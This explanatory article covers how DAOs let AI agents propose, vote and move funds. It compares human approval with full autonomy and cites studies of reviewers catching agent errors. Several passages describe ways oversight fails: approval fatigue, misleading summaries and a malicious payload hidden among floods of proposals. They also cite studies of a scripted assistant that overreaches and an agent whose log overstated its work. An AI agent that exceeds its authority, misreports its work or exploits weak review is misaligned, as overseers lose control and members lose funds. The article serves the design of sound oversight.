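# Human approval and full autonomy for AI agents in decentralised governance

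## How a decentralised organisation decides and where an AI agent can act

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that controls its money and rules through smart contracts and its members' votes. A smart contract is a program that can hold funds and executes as written on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. Some DAOs now give part of their work to AI agents, software that chooses and takes actions by itself. An agent may draft a proposal, vote on it, change a setting or move money, and members must decide how much of this it may do without a person's prior approval. Some agents run on language models, the technology behind chatbots. Others are conventional statistical or rule-based systems, which account for the best-documented cases.

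Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) became widely known in 2016, when The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, raised about $150 million and an attacker soon exploited a flaw in its smart contract. IEEE's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* reports that by the 2020s hundreds of DAOs were governing financial services, grant programmes and open-source projects, with billions of dollars between them. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, likens most DAOs to public companies, whose shareholders vote on proposals. After a company's vote, managers still have to carry out the decision, but a DAO's code can release the money without a manager.

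That money is the treasury, the funds a DAO controls. Members usually get their votes from a governance token, which most DAOs let people buy and sell, and a member with more tokens has more votes. Few holders want to study every decision, so they can lend their votes to a delegate, a person or program that casts them. Under the contracts in *How to set up on-chain governance*, a guide from OpenZeppelin, a firm that publishes reusable smart-contract code, tokens carry votes only if their holder has named a delegate. Holders who want to vote must name themselves. A result counts only if the voting power that takes part reaches a minimum, called the quorum. Most DAOs that use this kind of contract set the quorum at 4% of the token supply.

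Some organisations keep their treasury in a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders sign. *What is a DAO?*, an introduction on Ethereum's website, describes an arrangement in which five to 20 trusted members share the account and carry out the result once the others have voted. The vote does not move the funds directly, so members rely on the signers to follow the result.

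### One payment, from forum to treasury

Suppose a DAO wants to pay $50,000 in tokens to a team that maintains its software. The stages below follow OpenZeppelin's contracts, and the timings come from Uniswap, a crypto token exchange whose members vote with a token called UNI.

**Discussion.** Someone posts the idea on a forum and others debate it. Uniswap then runs a five-day poll off the blockchain, and the idea goes forward only with at least 10 million UNI in favour. Neither the discussion nor the poll is binding. A language model can summarise the thread, explain technical terms plainly or report where opinion seems to be settling. It cannot move money at this stage, but a slanted summary could still sway the people who later move it.

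**Proposal.** The proposer turns the idea into a payload, the exact instructions the contract will execute if the vote passes. For the grant, the payload is a single instruction to call the token's contract and transfer a given amount to a given wallet. The proposal also includes a description in ordinary language, but the contract executes only the payload. An agent can write both. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, describe a research system, AgentDAO, in which a language model turns a plain request into an executable payload. Software can also flag payloads that do not match their descriptions, which *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) singles out as a way to catch malicious proposals. Posting a proposal at Uniswap requires 1 million UNI in delegated votes, so an agent without them needs the help of a delegate who has them.

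**Vote.** Voting opens after two days. The contract fixes each delegate's voting power at that moment so that people can't vote twice with the same tokens. Delegates have seven days to vote for or against, or abstain. The grant passes if it receives at least 40 million UNI in favour and more votes for than against. An agent could advise a delegate at this stage or act as the delegate itself.

**Queue.** The payload waits two days in a timelock, a contract that holds an authorised action for a fixed time before it can execute. Anyone can read it there, and members who dislike the decision can withdraw their money, as OpenZeppelin notes. An agent could compare the waiting payload with what the members approved and raise an alarm if the two differ, but an alarm alone will not stop the payment. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a delay protects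 a DAO mainly when somebody, such as a guardian with emergency powers, can cancel or pause the action before the time runs out.

**Execution.** At Uniswap, anybody can now send the transaction that triggers the payment. The recipient and amount are already fixed, so a simple script can do it without exercising judgment. With a multisig, each signer can still refuse to sign, so an agent that holds one key has a say in whether the payment is made, and an agent that holds enough keys can spend the money alone.

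The poll, delay, vote and timelock take at least 16 days in total, not counting the forum discussion. That is tolerable for a grant, but other proposals change a setting, such as a fee or the amount that a lending service will accept as security, and markets can move considerably in 16 days. The practical reason for letting an agent skip stages is to avoid this delay. Members vote once to give the agent authority, and it then changes the setting or spends directly. The lending platform Aave does this for some of its risk settings with a conventional automated system.

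An agent's influence depends on its permissions at least as much as on its abilities. A language model without a private key can only advise, however capable it is, but even a crude script controls the treasury if it holds the only key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) classifies agents roughly along these lines, from those that only read the blockchain, through those that prepare transactions or execute them under delegated authority, to those that sign alone. A fifth class covers several agents working together. According to the survey, letting an agent sign is a large step because whoever holds a private key controls the assets behind it, and nobody can reverse a payment once the blockchain has finalised it, so a wrong transfer is usually a permanent loss.

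Very little of this is in use with language models. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026 revision) classified 855 projects that combine blockchains with AI, using data up to 1 September 2026. Of the 750 with a usable description, 91 mentioned governance, voting or DAOs, and 44 of those did so in a sentence that also named an agent. Of those 44, 23 described only the voting rights of token holders, 11 concerned rules for agents, and ten described agents that take part in governing. The survey found no project that reported using agents in production to check whether a DAO had carried out its votes faithfully. These counts rely on projects' own descriptions, so the number of working systems could well be lower than ten. However, the sample includes only projects with their own traded token, so it would miss a conventional system that a DAO hires from an outside contractor.

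### Who must act, and who can stop it

The stages can be combined in many ways, but the two most important facts about any payment are who must act for it to go through and who can prevent it. The table shows how the $50,000 grant would work under four arrangements that differ on these points, assuming that an agent has chosen the recipient and written the payload.

| Arrangement | Who must act for the grant to go out | Who can stop it |
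|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Human voters, who must reach the quorum and a majority (or human signers, with a multisig) | The voters, by voting no or by staying away; anyone with power to cancel, until execution |
| Optimistic approval | The agent, which queues the payment; no human has to agree | Whoever holds the veto, until the waiting period ends |
| Bounded autonomy | The agent, within limits that the members set earlier | The smart contract, if the payment breaks a limit; the members only by changing the limits or removing the agent beforehand |
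| Full autonomy | The agent alone | Nobody has a right to stop this particular payment |

Under prior approval, an action executes only after humans approve it, so it fails if nobody responds. Under optimistic approval, an action executes after a waiting period unless someone entitled to veto it does so, which means it goes ahead if nobody responds. People often confuse the two because both can include a delay and a veto. Nouns, a DAO that *What is a DAO?* uses as an example, executes a transaction automatically once it has a quorum and a majority, unless the founders veto it. This is prior approval with a veto added, because the founders can block a transaction but it still needs the members' vote. The grace or objection period that some DAOs place between the vote and the final result, described in *DAO-AI* (2025), belongs in the same category.

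Under bounded autonomy, the members set limits in advance and the agent acts within them without further approval. They might allow an agent to pay up to $10,000 a month to recipients on a list, with a contract enforcing both conditions. The contract would reject our $50,000 grant as a single payment but allow the agent to split it into five monthly payments to a listed team. Xia and colleagues express such a permission as a function that takes the agent, the transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny". The state matters because a payment allowed on the 3rd of the month can be denied on the 20th, once the budget has been spent or the agent's authority has expired. The people who wrote the limits never see the individual payments, so safety depends on how well they foresaw what the agent might do within those limits.

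With full autonomy, an agent's decision executes with no human approval, veto or case-by-case review. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes such a design as the last of three steps. The system identifies the groups that a grant proposal affects and creates an AI agent for each. The agents score the proposal against a list of weighted criteria, and the combined score is the DAO's final decision. People still have some influence, since someone chose the criteria and weights, but no person reviews the proposal itself. The paper presents the result as fast and "unbiased". The claim about speed is easy to accept, but the claim about bias is much less so, because the agents can share a blind spot that no person is there to notice.

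A dual-layer model is any design in which one layer, often an agent, proposes or acts and a second layer of humans approves or vetoes. Prior approval and optimistic approval both fit this definition when an agent is the first layer. Bounded autonomy fits only if a human can veto individual actions, and full autonomy does not fit. The term therefore doesn't specify whether humans must approve each action or can only object to it. For example, two DAOs may both advertise a dual-layer model even though one requires a human to approve every payment and the other lets payments through unless someone objects in time.

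### How many people stand behind a vote

The description so far assumes that the members as a whole read proposals and vote on them. Probably few DAOs have tried such direct democracy, though Weiss reports that Ali Yahya, a partner at the crypto arm of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in June 2026 that a decade of DAOs had shown "direct democracy is a bad idea".

Madhwal and colleagues provide the most recent measurements of voter turnout. They started with all 7,864 organisations on Tally, a website where DAOs hold votes on the blockchain, and removed test projects, duplicates, groups that had never had a proposal and those whose token they could not match to market prices. That left 54 DAOs, which they examined as of 5 October 2026. For each one, they averaged the votes cast on up to 20 recent proposals and divided by the total token supply. The median turnout across the 50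 DAOs with usable figures was about 4.3%. The mean was 9.4% because a few DAOs had much higher turnout than the rest.

A few delegates hold most of the delegated votes. In the 52 DAOs with data on delegates, the largest delegate held a median of about 42% of all delegated votes, and the ten largest together held about 98%. In the median DAO, two delegates were enough to reach half of the delegated votes.

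The researchers then counted how many of the largest delegates it would take to meet the quorum. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where they could do this, one delegate was enough. The same was true of 14 of the 23 DAOs that had completed a proposal in the previous year, so dormant organisations do not explain the result. In 11 further DAOs, the quorum was larger than all delegated votes combined, so no proposal can pass until more holders delegate. An agent that needs approval before it acts would be blocked until then, which the members may never have intended.

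A delegate who can meet the quorum alone can still be outvoted. Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens, holders have delegated 10 million of them, and the quorum is 4%, or 4 million votes. A delegate with 42% of the delegated votes has 4.2 million, enough to meet the quorum. If that delegate votes for the grant and nobody else votes, the grant passes. But the other delegates have 5.8 million votes and could defeat it if enough of them voted. The largest delegate's power therefore depends on turnout among the others, and a median turnout of 4.3% suggests that it is often low.

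These figures need some care because the sample leaves out DAOs that vote only off the blockchain, and the requirement for a market price favours projects with an actively traded token. The data also counts delegates by address, not by person. One person may control several addresses, which would make real power more concentrated than the figures show, while a single address may belong to an organisation that consults many people before it votes. Still, older studies found similar results. Xia and colleagues cite one that put average participation at 6.3%, and another, covering more than 370 proposals at Uniswap and the lending platform Compound, which found that three to five voters could decide most votes.

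A vote can still be a useful check on an agent. A professional delegate who reads the payload line by line may protect the treasury better than a thousand holders who vote yes without reading it. But this protection depends on the delegate's diligence and is lost if the delegate is careless, bribed or itself a piece of software. "Approval by the members" may mean approval by very few people, so a DAO that relies on it to restrain an agent needs to know who they are and whether they read what they approve.

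## Human approval before anything executes

Under prior approval, an agent can prepare a payment in full, but nothing leaves the treasury until people agree. Suppose a language model has chosen the maintenance team for the $50,000 grant and written the payload. Software then simulates the payment by running the payload on a copy of the blockchain's current state and listing what changed, such as balances, settings and permissions. For the grant, the list should show only that the treasury has $50,000 less in tokens and the team's wallet has $50,000 more.

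People then compare the payload and the simulated result with what the DAO meant to do, and they vote or sign. If they approve, the contract executes exactly that payload. If they refuse or never answer, nothing executes. According to Algithami, the check should come before execution because a language model can produce different output from the same request, while a blockchain carries out any valid instruction it receives and cannot undo it.

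### A vote or a second key

In a member vote, the agent only makes the proposal. The developer guide of Realms, a governance application for DAOs on the Solana blockchain, describes agents that create a proposal in response to a trigger, such as the date of a scheduled payment. From there the proposal follows much the same process as at Uniswap. The guide recommends that the agent's wallet hold only enough to pay transaction fees, and that developers limit how many actions the agent can take in a short period. The limit also protects voters, because an agent can write proposals far faster than people can read them.

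In a multisig account, the agent can hold one of the keys. For example, an account might require two signatures from three keys, one held by the agent and two by people. The agent signs the grant, and it goes out once either person also signs. This is prior human approval only if the account requires more signatures than agents have keys. It also helps if the people can provide enough signatures without the agent, as they can here. If an account had only two keys and required both signatures, a broken agent would freeze the money.

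A co-signer can answer within minutes, while a member vote can take weeks, but one person then decides for all the members. This may matter less than it seems, because one or two delegates often decide member votes, and a named co-signer at least knows they are responsible for checking.

### What people actually approve

Human approval has to apply to the payload itself, not just to the agent's summary of it. A summary of the grant might read "pay the maintenance team for six months of work", which would also fit a payload that pays the wrong wallet or ten times the right amount. If people approved only the summary, the agent could fill in the details afterwards.

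Contracts use a hash, a short string computed from data, to check that the payload being executed is the one that was approved. OpenZeppelin's contracts identify each proposal by a hash of its payload and description. Whoever triggers the payment has to supply the payload again, and the contract rejects it if the hash doesn't match. Multisigs generally work in a similar way, with each signature covering one particular transaction, so nobody can reuse a signature for a $50,000 payment to send $500,000 somewhere else.

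The contract can verify that the payload is the one people approved, but not that its description was true. The description can be wrong even if the agent isn't malicious. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people used a language-model agent that browses the web. One person asked it to put a pizza in a shopping cart, then added garlic puffs and fries to the request. The person believed the agent's log, which listed all three items, but the cart held only two.

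Reading the payload directly is safer but can also mislead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and people's files, and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a command to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever the script contains.

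A payload that calls an outside contract has the same weakness if somebody can replace that contract's code before execution. Simulation helps by showing the payload's effects, but only as of the moment it is run, so it is worth repeating after a seven-day vote and a two-day timelock.

### Scoring a proposal before the decision

These checks can establish that a payload does what its description says, but they don't help decide whether the grant is a good idea. *QOC DAO*, a November 2025 paper by Marc Jansen and Christophe Verdot, proposes a framework for organising that decision. QOC stands for question, option and criterion.

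The question is usually "Should the DAO support this proposal?" and the options are yes and no. The members fix a list of criteria in advance, such as technical feasibility or fit with the DAO's mission, and give each a weight above 0 and up to 100. Evaluators then score how well each option meets each criterion, from 0 to 100. The total for an option is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion:

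S(oₖ) = Σⱼ wⱼ · e(k, j)

Here oₖ is the option, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and e(k, j) is the option's score on that criterion. The option with the highest total wins. When several people take part, the framework first averages their weights and scores.

Suppose the members weight mission at 40, feasibility at 30 and cost at 30. "Yes" to the grant scores 80, 70 and 30 on these criteria, and "no" scores 30, 40 and 70. The totals are 6,200 for yes and 4,500 for no. If the evaluator misjudged the mission and the right score for yes was 30, the total for yes falls to 4,200 and the grant loses. A member who sees only the totals couldn't notice the mistake, but the framework also reports the score on each criterion. A rejected applicant would learn more from that report than from a count of votes.

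Jansen and Verdot propose introducing AI in three steps. In the first, members do the scoring, and their voting power determines how much their scores count. To guard against manipulation, the system may discard scores that lie far from the average. But it could then also discard the score of a lone member who has found a security hole and gives a 5 where everyone else gave an 80.

In the second step, language-model agents representing the affected groups do the scoring, and the system gives the members the combined score as a recommendation. The members make the final decision, so this is prior approval. In the third step, the fully autonomous design from the previous section, the combined score is the decision. The two steps are otherwise almost the same, so a DAO that had built the second could reach the third by removing the members' vote. This makes development easier, but it is a little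 worrying for oversight.

Jansen and Verdot tested much less than they proposed. They took 102 decisions that one organisation, PowerDAO, made between December 2023 and September 2025, and had three OpenAI models score each proposal. GPT-4-mini reached the same decision as the members in 68 cases (67%), GPT-5-mini in 56 (55%) and GPT-5 in 53 (52%). The members had accepted 70 of the 102 proposals, so a program that always answered yes would have agreed with them 69% of the time, more often than any of the models.

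GPT-5 was the strictest of the three models. It accepted only three of the 32 proposals that members had rejected, but it also rejected 46 of the 70 they had accepted. The paper treats this strictness as a possible advantage where a bad approval is expensive. It weights accepting a proposal that members rejected ten times as heavily as the opposite mistake, which gives GPT-5 the lowest weighted error of the three, at 76. But rejecting all 102 proposals would have scored 70, so this figure isn't evidence that GPT-5 can distinguish the proposals members liked from those they didn't. Its acceptance rates are some evidence that it can, since it accepted about a third of the proposals members had accepted and a tenth of those they had rejected.

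No members made decisions with a recommendation in front of them. The test compares models with past votes, which may have been mistaken. The second and third steps remain proposals. *QOC DAO* also cites a 2025 case study of another organisation, KlimaDAO, in which a language model's recommendations matched about 97% of past decisions. This higher figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often KlimaDAO's members voted yes.

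### How often reviewers notice a mistake

Prior approval protects the treasury only if approvers can tell a bad payload from a good one. The best recent evidence on whether people can do this comes from people who checked agents doing other kinds of work.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached.

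Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the second and third, participants judged the correctness of answers that a web-browsing agent had already produced. The researchers varied how they displayed the agent's work.

| Arrangement | People | Errors caught | Sound work not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan: person approves every action | 34 | 60% | 6% |
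| Yan: language model screens actions first | 44 | 54% | 3% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study: flowchart of the agent's steps | 12 | 39% | 8% |
| Second study: short text with citations | 12 | 52% | 17% |
| Second study: checklist of requirements and assumptions | 12 | 65% | 0% |
| Third study: ordinary log of the agent's steps | 12 | 54% | 8% |
| Third study: log with linked checklist | 12 | 54% | 0% |

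The percentages for the third study are calculated from its published averages, which imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Across both sets of experiments, reviewers caught about half of the errors and seldom rejected sound work. They did much more than rubber-stamp what they were shown, but they missed far more errors than most people probably expect when they hear that a human approves every payment.

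People's decisions differed widely between actions, which the averages don't show. In Yan's first group, 30 of 34 people allowed the assistant to phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven allowed it to announce publicly that the user was travelling. People seem to have considered whether an action was harmful more than whether they had authorised it. They also decided quickly, taking 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds an action.

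This is fairly similar to co-signing small, routine payments. It is less like voting on a large grant, where delegates have days to read and their own tokens may lose value if they decide badly. Every request Yan's participants saw also described the action accurately and in plain words, which co-signers often can't count on.

In Yan's study, the first group approved about 73% of all the agent's requests and 40% of the overreaching ones. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the overreaching requests that reached them. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

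A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, however. If 198 of 200 payloads are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the 200. A better sign of attention is how much less often reviewers approve bad payloads than sound ones.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both build agents, name approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation requests, because people get used to the requests and stop reading them. The document also describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks that would deliberately wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary. In a DAO, an attacker with enough votes to make proposals could try the same thing by flooding the forum with proposals and hiding a malicious payload in one of them.

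In the web-browsing studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart presented that process most clearly, and people caught the fewest errors with it. Many people checked the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and overlooked a mistake elsewhere.

The improved display in the third study also made people more confident in the errors they accepted, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The study had only 12 participants, so the identical catch rates could be due to chance, but a display that makes people more confident without making them more accurate is a poor choice for a treasury.

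Of these tasks, judging a finished answer is the most like a delegate's work on a grant proposal. But people in the third study probably caught errors more reliably than a delegate would, because half of the answers were wrong and the researchers had asked them to look for errors. A delegate may read a hundred sound payloads for each bad one.

Errors that trigger no warning are especially hard to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some had a defect that visibly failed a check, and some had a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily found the defects that failed a check but often missed those that passed, and were often highly confident when they missed them. In interviews before the experiment, one user described checking an agent's work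 at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some professional developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. A DAO reviewer who relies on simulation in the same way could approve a payload that runs perfectly but pays the wrong team.

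The participants in these experiments all worked alone. In a DAO vote, many people can inspect the same payload and discuss it in public, so one member who spots a problem might warn the rest. But each delegate might just as easily assume that another has checked. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger.

### When a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer can catch some of the harmful payloads that the first one misses. Suppose an agent writes 200 payloads a month, two of them harmful, and a single reviewer misses half of the harmful ones. On average, 12 harmful payloads get through each year. If a second, equally fallible reviewer must also sign, and the two work independently, the chance that both miss a given harmful payload is ½ × ½, or a quarter, so the average falls to six a year.

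Suppose instead that both reviewers rely on the same summary, which the agent wrote, and that it omits the problem in one of the two harmful payloads. Both reviewers catch the other payload and miss this one. Together they miss half, the same as either would alone, so the DAO is back to 12 missed payloads a year despite paying for two reviewers.

Most real pairs will fall somewhere between. If each reviewer misses a share m, and r is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always miss the same things), the chance that both miss is

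m² + r · m(1 − m)

With m at one half, this gives 25% when r is 0, 37.5% when r is 0.5 and 50% when r is 1. Adding reviewers doesn't help when r is 1. Seven independent reviewers would all miss the same payload less than 1% of the time, but if all seven read only the same misleading summary, they would miss it as often as one reviewer would.

This arithmetic holds for co-signing, where a single refusal blocks the payment. Under majority voting, one refusal may not be enough. If three voters with equal power each independently miss half of the harmful payloads and vote yes whenever they see no problem, a harmful payload passes half the time, because only two of them need to miss it. The rate is the same with five voters or fifty-one. Adding voters lowers the rate if each misses fewer than half of the harmful payloads, and raises it if each misses more.

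Discussion can prevent a bad result, because a voter who finds the problem and explains it on the forum helps other voters see it too. A public discussion period may therefore improve safety more than a higher quorum would.

Extra signatures also block more sound payments. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 6% of sound payloads, as Yan's participants did, one reviewer blocks about 12 of the 198 sound payloads each month and an independent pair blocks about 23. Over two months, the second reviewer prevents one harmful payment but wrongly blocks about 22 more sound ones. If a harmful payment loses $50,000, the second reviewer is worthwhile as long as each wrongful block costs less than about $2,300. Delaying a large grant by a week usually costs less than that. For a $200 reimbursement, a second signature probably isn't worth the time it takes.

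### The work of managing the agent

All this checking takes hours, which is a problem if the agent was meant to save time. Nathan Schneider, who works with Metagov, a non-profit research collective that studies online governance, writes in *Constitutional agents for online governance* that, according to research at Metagov, bringing AI into governance probably just moves effort from the work people used to do to managing the bots. Schneider gives no count of the hours involved.

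*Online Governance Surfaces and Attention Economies*, a related Metagov paper by Schneider, Nabben and colleagues (2025), treats members' attention as something a DAO can run out of. It draws on three blockchain cases to develop rules of thumb for judging whether a system's demands on attention are appropriate, efficient and just. In *New Paper*, Nabben explains that older theories of how communities manage shared resources give too little weight to how people's attention is engaged and kept over time.

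Whether Schneider's objection holds depends on whether the DAO needs the extra payloads an agent writes. As a rough example, suppose a DAO handles 40 payloads a month. Each takes half an hour to write, and two reviewers spend ten minutes each checking it, for a total of about 33 hours. An agent then takes over the writing, and because writing now takes members almost no time, the number of payloads grows to 200. Review alone takes 67 hours. The members work twice as long as before, as Schneider complains, but they process five times as many payloads, and each takes 20 minutes of human time instead of 50.

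The calculation leaves out the time people spend setting up and correcting the agent, and it assumes that every review takes equally long. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a study of automating governance reviews in organisations, warns against the second assumption because once software handles the routine cases, the exceptions left to people may be harder than the average case was.

People may also become worse at work they hand to a model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that when self-governing online communities hand moderation to a language model, volunteers who stop applying the rules lose expertise, and communities may reword their rules until the model interprets them properly. Something similar could happen under the second step of *QOC DAO*. Members who no longer score proposals would get less practice at spotting a bad score, and the criteria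 might gradually shift towards what a model can score easily.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the general case in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI erodes the skills needed to supervise it. Their position paper draws on research into older kinds of automation as well as AI, but it collects remedies, several of which suit a DAO.

Machine checks probably give the most benefit for the attention they require, which is almost none. Before running a simulation, the DAO can write down what the payload should do, for instance that the treasury falls by exactly $50,000, that only one listed wallet gains, and that nobody's permissions change. Software then rejects any payload with a different effect. This makes a silent fault visible, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily noticed visible failures. Reviewers should spend their time on whether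 the team deserves the grant, which no simulation can determine.

To reduce the shared blind spot, a second model can describe the payload and its simulated effects without seeing the first agent's text, so that each reviewer can start from a different description. Reviewers can also write down their own view before they see any recommendation, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest because people tend to settle near the first answer they are shown. Either practice should lower the correlation r, though two models may still make the same mistakes.

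Members may also find it hard to tell how independent a second check is. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) audited 63 publicly available artefacts related to AI agents and found that records of actions were much easier to inspect than the independence of whatever validates them. A DAO that pays for a second summary should at least know which model produces it and what information that model receives.

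None of this measures how often a particular reviewer misses a problem. With two harmful payloads a month, a DAO would need a long time to tell a reviewer who misses half of them from one who misses a fifth. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors among the real ones, as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans to test their screeners. Ten planted payloads a month would give a useful estimate within a season. The planted payloads must stay in a review queue that cannot reach the treasury, since one that passed a real vote would execute. Mitchell and colleagues also caution that such tests amount to workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to game the measure.

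The remaining remedy is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. A DAO could group its 200 payments into 20 batches of ten. Reviewers would then see related payments side by side, which makes a duplicate or a suspicious total easier to spot. The benefit may be small, because in Yan's results, cutting the number of requests from 18 to ten did not raise the share of overreach that people caught. If a reviewer removes one bad payment from a batch, the batch's fingerprint also changes, so it needs a new approval.

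Members could go further and approve one monthly budget in place of 200 payments, but that would replace prior approval with bounded autonomy.

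## AI agents that cast members' votes

A member vote counts as human approval only if people cast the votes. Suppose one language model writes the payload for the $50,000 grant and the members' own agents then vote for it. The contract counts these votes like any others, because it checks only that each one comes from an address with voting power. The grant reaches quorum and wins a majority, and the DAO can truthfully report that its members approved it, although perhaps no person has read the proposal.

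Agents also weaken the crude safeguard that quorum rules provide. In a DAO where only a few per cent of tokens usually vote, a proposal that nobody notices fails for lack of a quorum. If agents vote on every proposal, their votes alone can meet the quorum.

### How much of the vote the member keeps

An agent that only advises might summarise a grant proposal and recommend a yes vote, but it leaves the voting to the member. An agent can also fill in the ballot and wait for the member to confirm it. In both cases, a member who does nothing casts no vote.

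If the agent votes by default and the member can override it before the deadline, the member's silence results in a vote. This is optimistic approval applied to a single ballot, whereas under prior approval the agent votes only after the member agrees. Under a standing mandate, the member states some preferences once, and the agent votes on every later proposal, possibly without the member ever hearing about a particular vote, until the member withdraws the authority.

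Products mix these arrangements. For instance, a member who gives an agent a standing mandate can often override its votes, but this right is of little use if the member doesn't know that a vote is under way.

### Buterin's AI stewards

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed in February 2026 that DAO members use AI to cast their routine votes. *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes his plan for each member to run a personal language model trained on their past messages and stated values. The model would vote on ordinary matters and refer key issues to its owner. If it could not tell how the owner would vote, it would ask and supply the background. Buterin argues that DAOs face thousands of decisions in many fields, and that most people lack the time or skill to be expert in even one. Today they assign their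 votes to a large delegate and then have little influence over what the delegate does.

The weak point is how the agent decides which proposals to refer to a person. An attacker who wants to drain a treasury will try to make the proposal look routine, and an agent that is confident in the wrong classification won't refer it. Members could reduce this risk with a fixed rule, such as referring every payload that changes permissions, so that the decision to involve a person doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

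Buterin's plan also includes privacy tools. A zero-knowledge proof would let members show that they are entitled to vote without revealing their wallet address or their choice. This makes it harder to bribe or coerce voters and stops small holders from copying large ones. For confidential matters, such as a job application or a legal dispute, the model would work inside a protected environment. One option is multi-party computation, which divides a calculation among several computers so that none of them sees all the data. Another is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read.

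The model would then return a judgement without releasing the confidential material, even to its owner. That protects the job applicant, but an owner who can't see the evidence has little basis for overriding the vote. The sealed processor also has to be trustworthy. According to FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), a report of a talk in Singapore, Buterin expects security questions to eventually reach the hardware.

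To deal with spam, agents would bet on whether the DAO will accept a proposal, and they would earn money from good bets. In an earlier debate, which ForkLog reported in September 2025, Sreeram Kannan, founder of the blockchain project EigenLayer, objected that markets suit funding decisions poorly because there is often no objective answer to what is worth funding. Bets on acceptance can be settled because it is clear whether a proposal passed. But they reward agents for predicting what the majority will do, so agents would profit from betting that a bad proposal will pass if it is sure to do so.

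### What has actually voted

Buterin's stewards are a proposal. In 2025 the NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, described a similar plan for "digital twins", AI delegates that would learn a member's preferences and vote accordingly. It intended to start with chatbot-like advisers and introduce the delegates later. The twins had no voting power at that stage.

DeGov's *Does IOTA plan to explore Agentic Delegators?* describes the DeGov Agent, an AI delegate that analyses each proposal, the comments on it and poll results, then votes automatically before the deadline and publishes its reasons. The agent is active in the DAO of ENS, a naming service for blockchain addresses, and in Lazy Summer Protocol, an investment service. The post doesn't state how many votes the agent holds in either. Unlike a steward or a twin, it is a single delegate shared by everyone who lends it votes,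 so it cannot follow each person's preferences.

Event Horizon's agents have had far more power, in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum itself. In September 2024 the DAO lent 7 million ARB, its governance token, to a voting pool run by Event Horizon. The loan was for one year, according to L2BEAT, a research group and Arbitrum delegate. Small holders could join the pool and vote with much more power than their own tokens gave them.

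Few members voted through Event Horizon's pool at first. A delegate writing in *Event Horizon Updates* recalled an estimate of more than 2,600 voters, but for the first six months the pool had about 10 to 15 per proposal, by the company's own count. The company concluded that extra votes gave people a reason to take part but did not reduce the work of reading forums, joining calls and voting twice on the same matter. In spring 2025 it switched to language-model agents. Members spent less than two minutes answering a few questions, and the agent voted for them from then on. Within two weeks the number of voters rose from about ten to 150.

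Event Horizon calculated that each voter now represented about 43,000 ARB, as much as roughly the 65th-largest voter in the DAO. This average overstates what a member controlled. According to Event Horizon's documentation, the agents vote on a copy of each proposal, and the pool's entire voting power then goes to the winning side. If 187 agents voted yes or no, 94 of them could direct all 7 million ARB. The other 93 members' shares would count toward the side they opposed, even if their agents had represented them perfectly.

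Members could preview their agent's vote and override it. Event Horizon also advertised that agents could finish the whole voting process in minutes, which might make it difficult for members to step in. An agent could draft its vote immediately and submit it just before the deadline, which would give members time to object, but then the process would be no faster.

The DAO also had an outside check, because the MSS, a team of multisig signers that held the lent tokens, could veto the pool's vote. Event Horizon planned to extend the veto period to 22 hours after the pool's vote closed. It later offered to make the pool abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it. This would have removed most of the danger, but also most of the reason for having the agents vote, because their votes would have counted only where they made no difference to the result.

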